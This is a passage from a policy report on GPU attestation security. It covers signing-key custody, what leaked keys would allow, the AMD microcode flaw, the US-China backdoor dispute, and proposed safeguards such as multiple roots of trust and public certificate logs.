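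| Intel and Nvidia on Google Cloud, CENSUS | Rented machine and public tools | Some measurements impossible to reproduce | CENSUS asked Google and Intel for comments |

Reviewers of AMD's and Intel's products could read the code, but none of the works discussed here is a public review of the H100's firmware with the same access. The longer lists of flaws in AMD's and Intel's products therefore do not mean that these products are less secure than Nvidia's.

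### Signing keys, certificates and silicon

A reviewer who reads a chip's source code can learn how the chip uses a key but not who else has a copy. Intel, for example, keeps copies of its processors' root keys, and CENSUS points out that Intel could alter an attestation report and sign it again without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a customer cannot rule it out by reviewing TDX's code.

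A thief with one GPU's device identity key could impersonate only that GPU, but leaks of Nvidia's other keys could affect many:

- With a firmware-signing key, a thief could make altered firmware pass the GPU's start-up checks. Its new measurement might still give it away, unless the altered code was the code that takes the measurements.
- With the key for reference values, a thief could list the altered firmware's measurement as correct.
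- With a certificate authority's key, a thief could certify a "GPU" that was only a program on an ordinary computer.

None of the works discussed here documents a leak of a GPU manufacturer's signing keys. The AMD microcode flaw described earlier had a similar effect without a leak. Google's advisory, quoted in Security Affairs, attributes the flaw to an insecure hash function in AMD's signature check.

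In the toy exchange, nonce 58 with measurement 22 gives the hash 14, and so does nonce 57 with measurement 23. The signature 20 is therefore valid for both reports, although the chip signed only the first. In a real system, someone who can find such a match can reuse the manufacturer's signature on a different file without knowing the manufacturer's private key.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*, Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and it became public on 3 February 2025. The delay gave AMD's customers time to install the fix, but people renting machines from those customers had no public warning for more than four months. Google Cloud lists the minimum version numbers that a customer should now find in an attestation report.

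If a signing key is stolen, the manufacturer has to make the chip reject that key, which may be impossible if the chip's read-only code has no way to reject keys. A new version number would not help if the chip still trusted the stolen key.

If an employee certifies a false device, the device's reports will pass the ordinary checks. Reviewers would need the factory's production and certificate records to discover that no such chip exists.

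They would also need to check that the silicon matches the design. Someone could open a chip and compare its circuits with the design, but this may destroy the chip and provides little evidence about the others. Suppose a manufacturer altered five GPUs in a shipment of 10,000. An inspector who destroyed 50 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of finding one. At $30,000 each, the 50 GPUs would cost $1.5 million.

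### The dispute over backdoors

These limits matter most when the buyer suspects the manufacturer or its government. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. At about the same time, President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China, but analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

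The source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent is public, but this does not settle whether the firmware contains a backdoor, because NVIDIA still supplies the reference values and runs the verifier. A buyer who fears a backdoor gains little from a report that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA intended. Reports of ordinary flaws do not settle the question either, since a bug in debug access is not evidence that someone put it there on purpose.

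Nvidia could offer China's regulator the kind of access that AMD and Intel gave Google. Reviewers might then find a backdoor in the code, but the access could also help the Chinese government find flaws it could use to defeat US location checks. For the same reason, the US could object to letting a rival inspect a verifier. A design that remains secure when everyone can read it would remove much of this conflict, but the security of chips already in use may depend partly on secrecy.

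### Open designs, several roots of trust and public logs

With an open root of trust such as Caliptra, both governments could read the same code without asking each other's permission. But publishing code does not ensure that its flaws are found. In TDX 1.5, dangerous flaws remained in public code until specialists spent months looking for them. Each government would still have to pay for its own reviews and be able to reproduce the firmware's measurement, and the problems of silicon and key custody would remain.

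Requiring approval from several roots of trust could reduce dependence on one manufacturer. Suppose two chips must each approve the GPU's firmware, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both chips are compromised is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But if there is a 0.5% chance that one shared cause compromises both, that chance is at least 50 times higher.

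The Microchip security chip on some H100 boards helps if the GPU's own firmware check fails. It does not protect a buyer from Nvidia, because both chips accept firmware that Nvidia has signed. To protect the buyer, the Microchip chip would have to accept only firmware approved by someone the buyer trusts, such as a Chinese laboratory. The US would then worry that the laboratory could block a security update. Even with this change, neither chip could monitor everything happening inside the GPU.

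Requiring both chips to approve also means that a legitimate GPU stops working if either chip fails. Accepting approvals from any two of three chips would avoid this. If each chip has the same independent 1% risk of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is about three in 10,000. The parties would have to agree on the third chip.

A public log of certificates would address false devices more directly. The manufacturer would add each device identity certificate to a list that it could extend but not secretly rewrite. Suppose the first three certificates are the numbers 12, 20 and 9. With the toy hash, the log starts at 12 and becomes 32 after the second certificate. Adding the third gives 41, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 33, so the log becomes 8. If someone later removed the 20, the final value would be 21, and anyone who had saved the 8 would notice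 the change. Real logs use secure hashes and more efficient calculations.

Verifiers would accept only GPUs whose certificates were in the log, so anyone who certified a fake GPU would have to leave a public record of it. An auditor could compare the number of entries with the number of chips made, but would need honest production figures, which Nvidia might object to revealing. Governments would also have to compare their saved values with one another, in case the log's operator showed them different lists.

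A similar log of firmware and reference values would make it harder for Nvidia to secretly give one buyer a special version. The buyer could check that its GPUs had the same firmware as everyone else's, but this check would not detect a backdoor in the common version. The log also would not reveal a copied device identity key, because the copy would use a genuine certificate already on the list.
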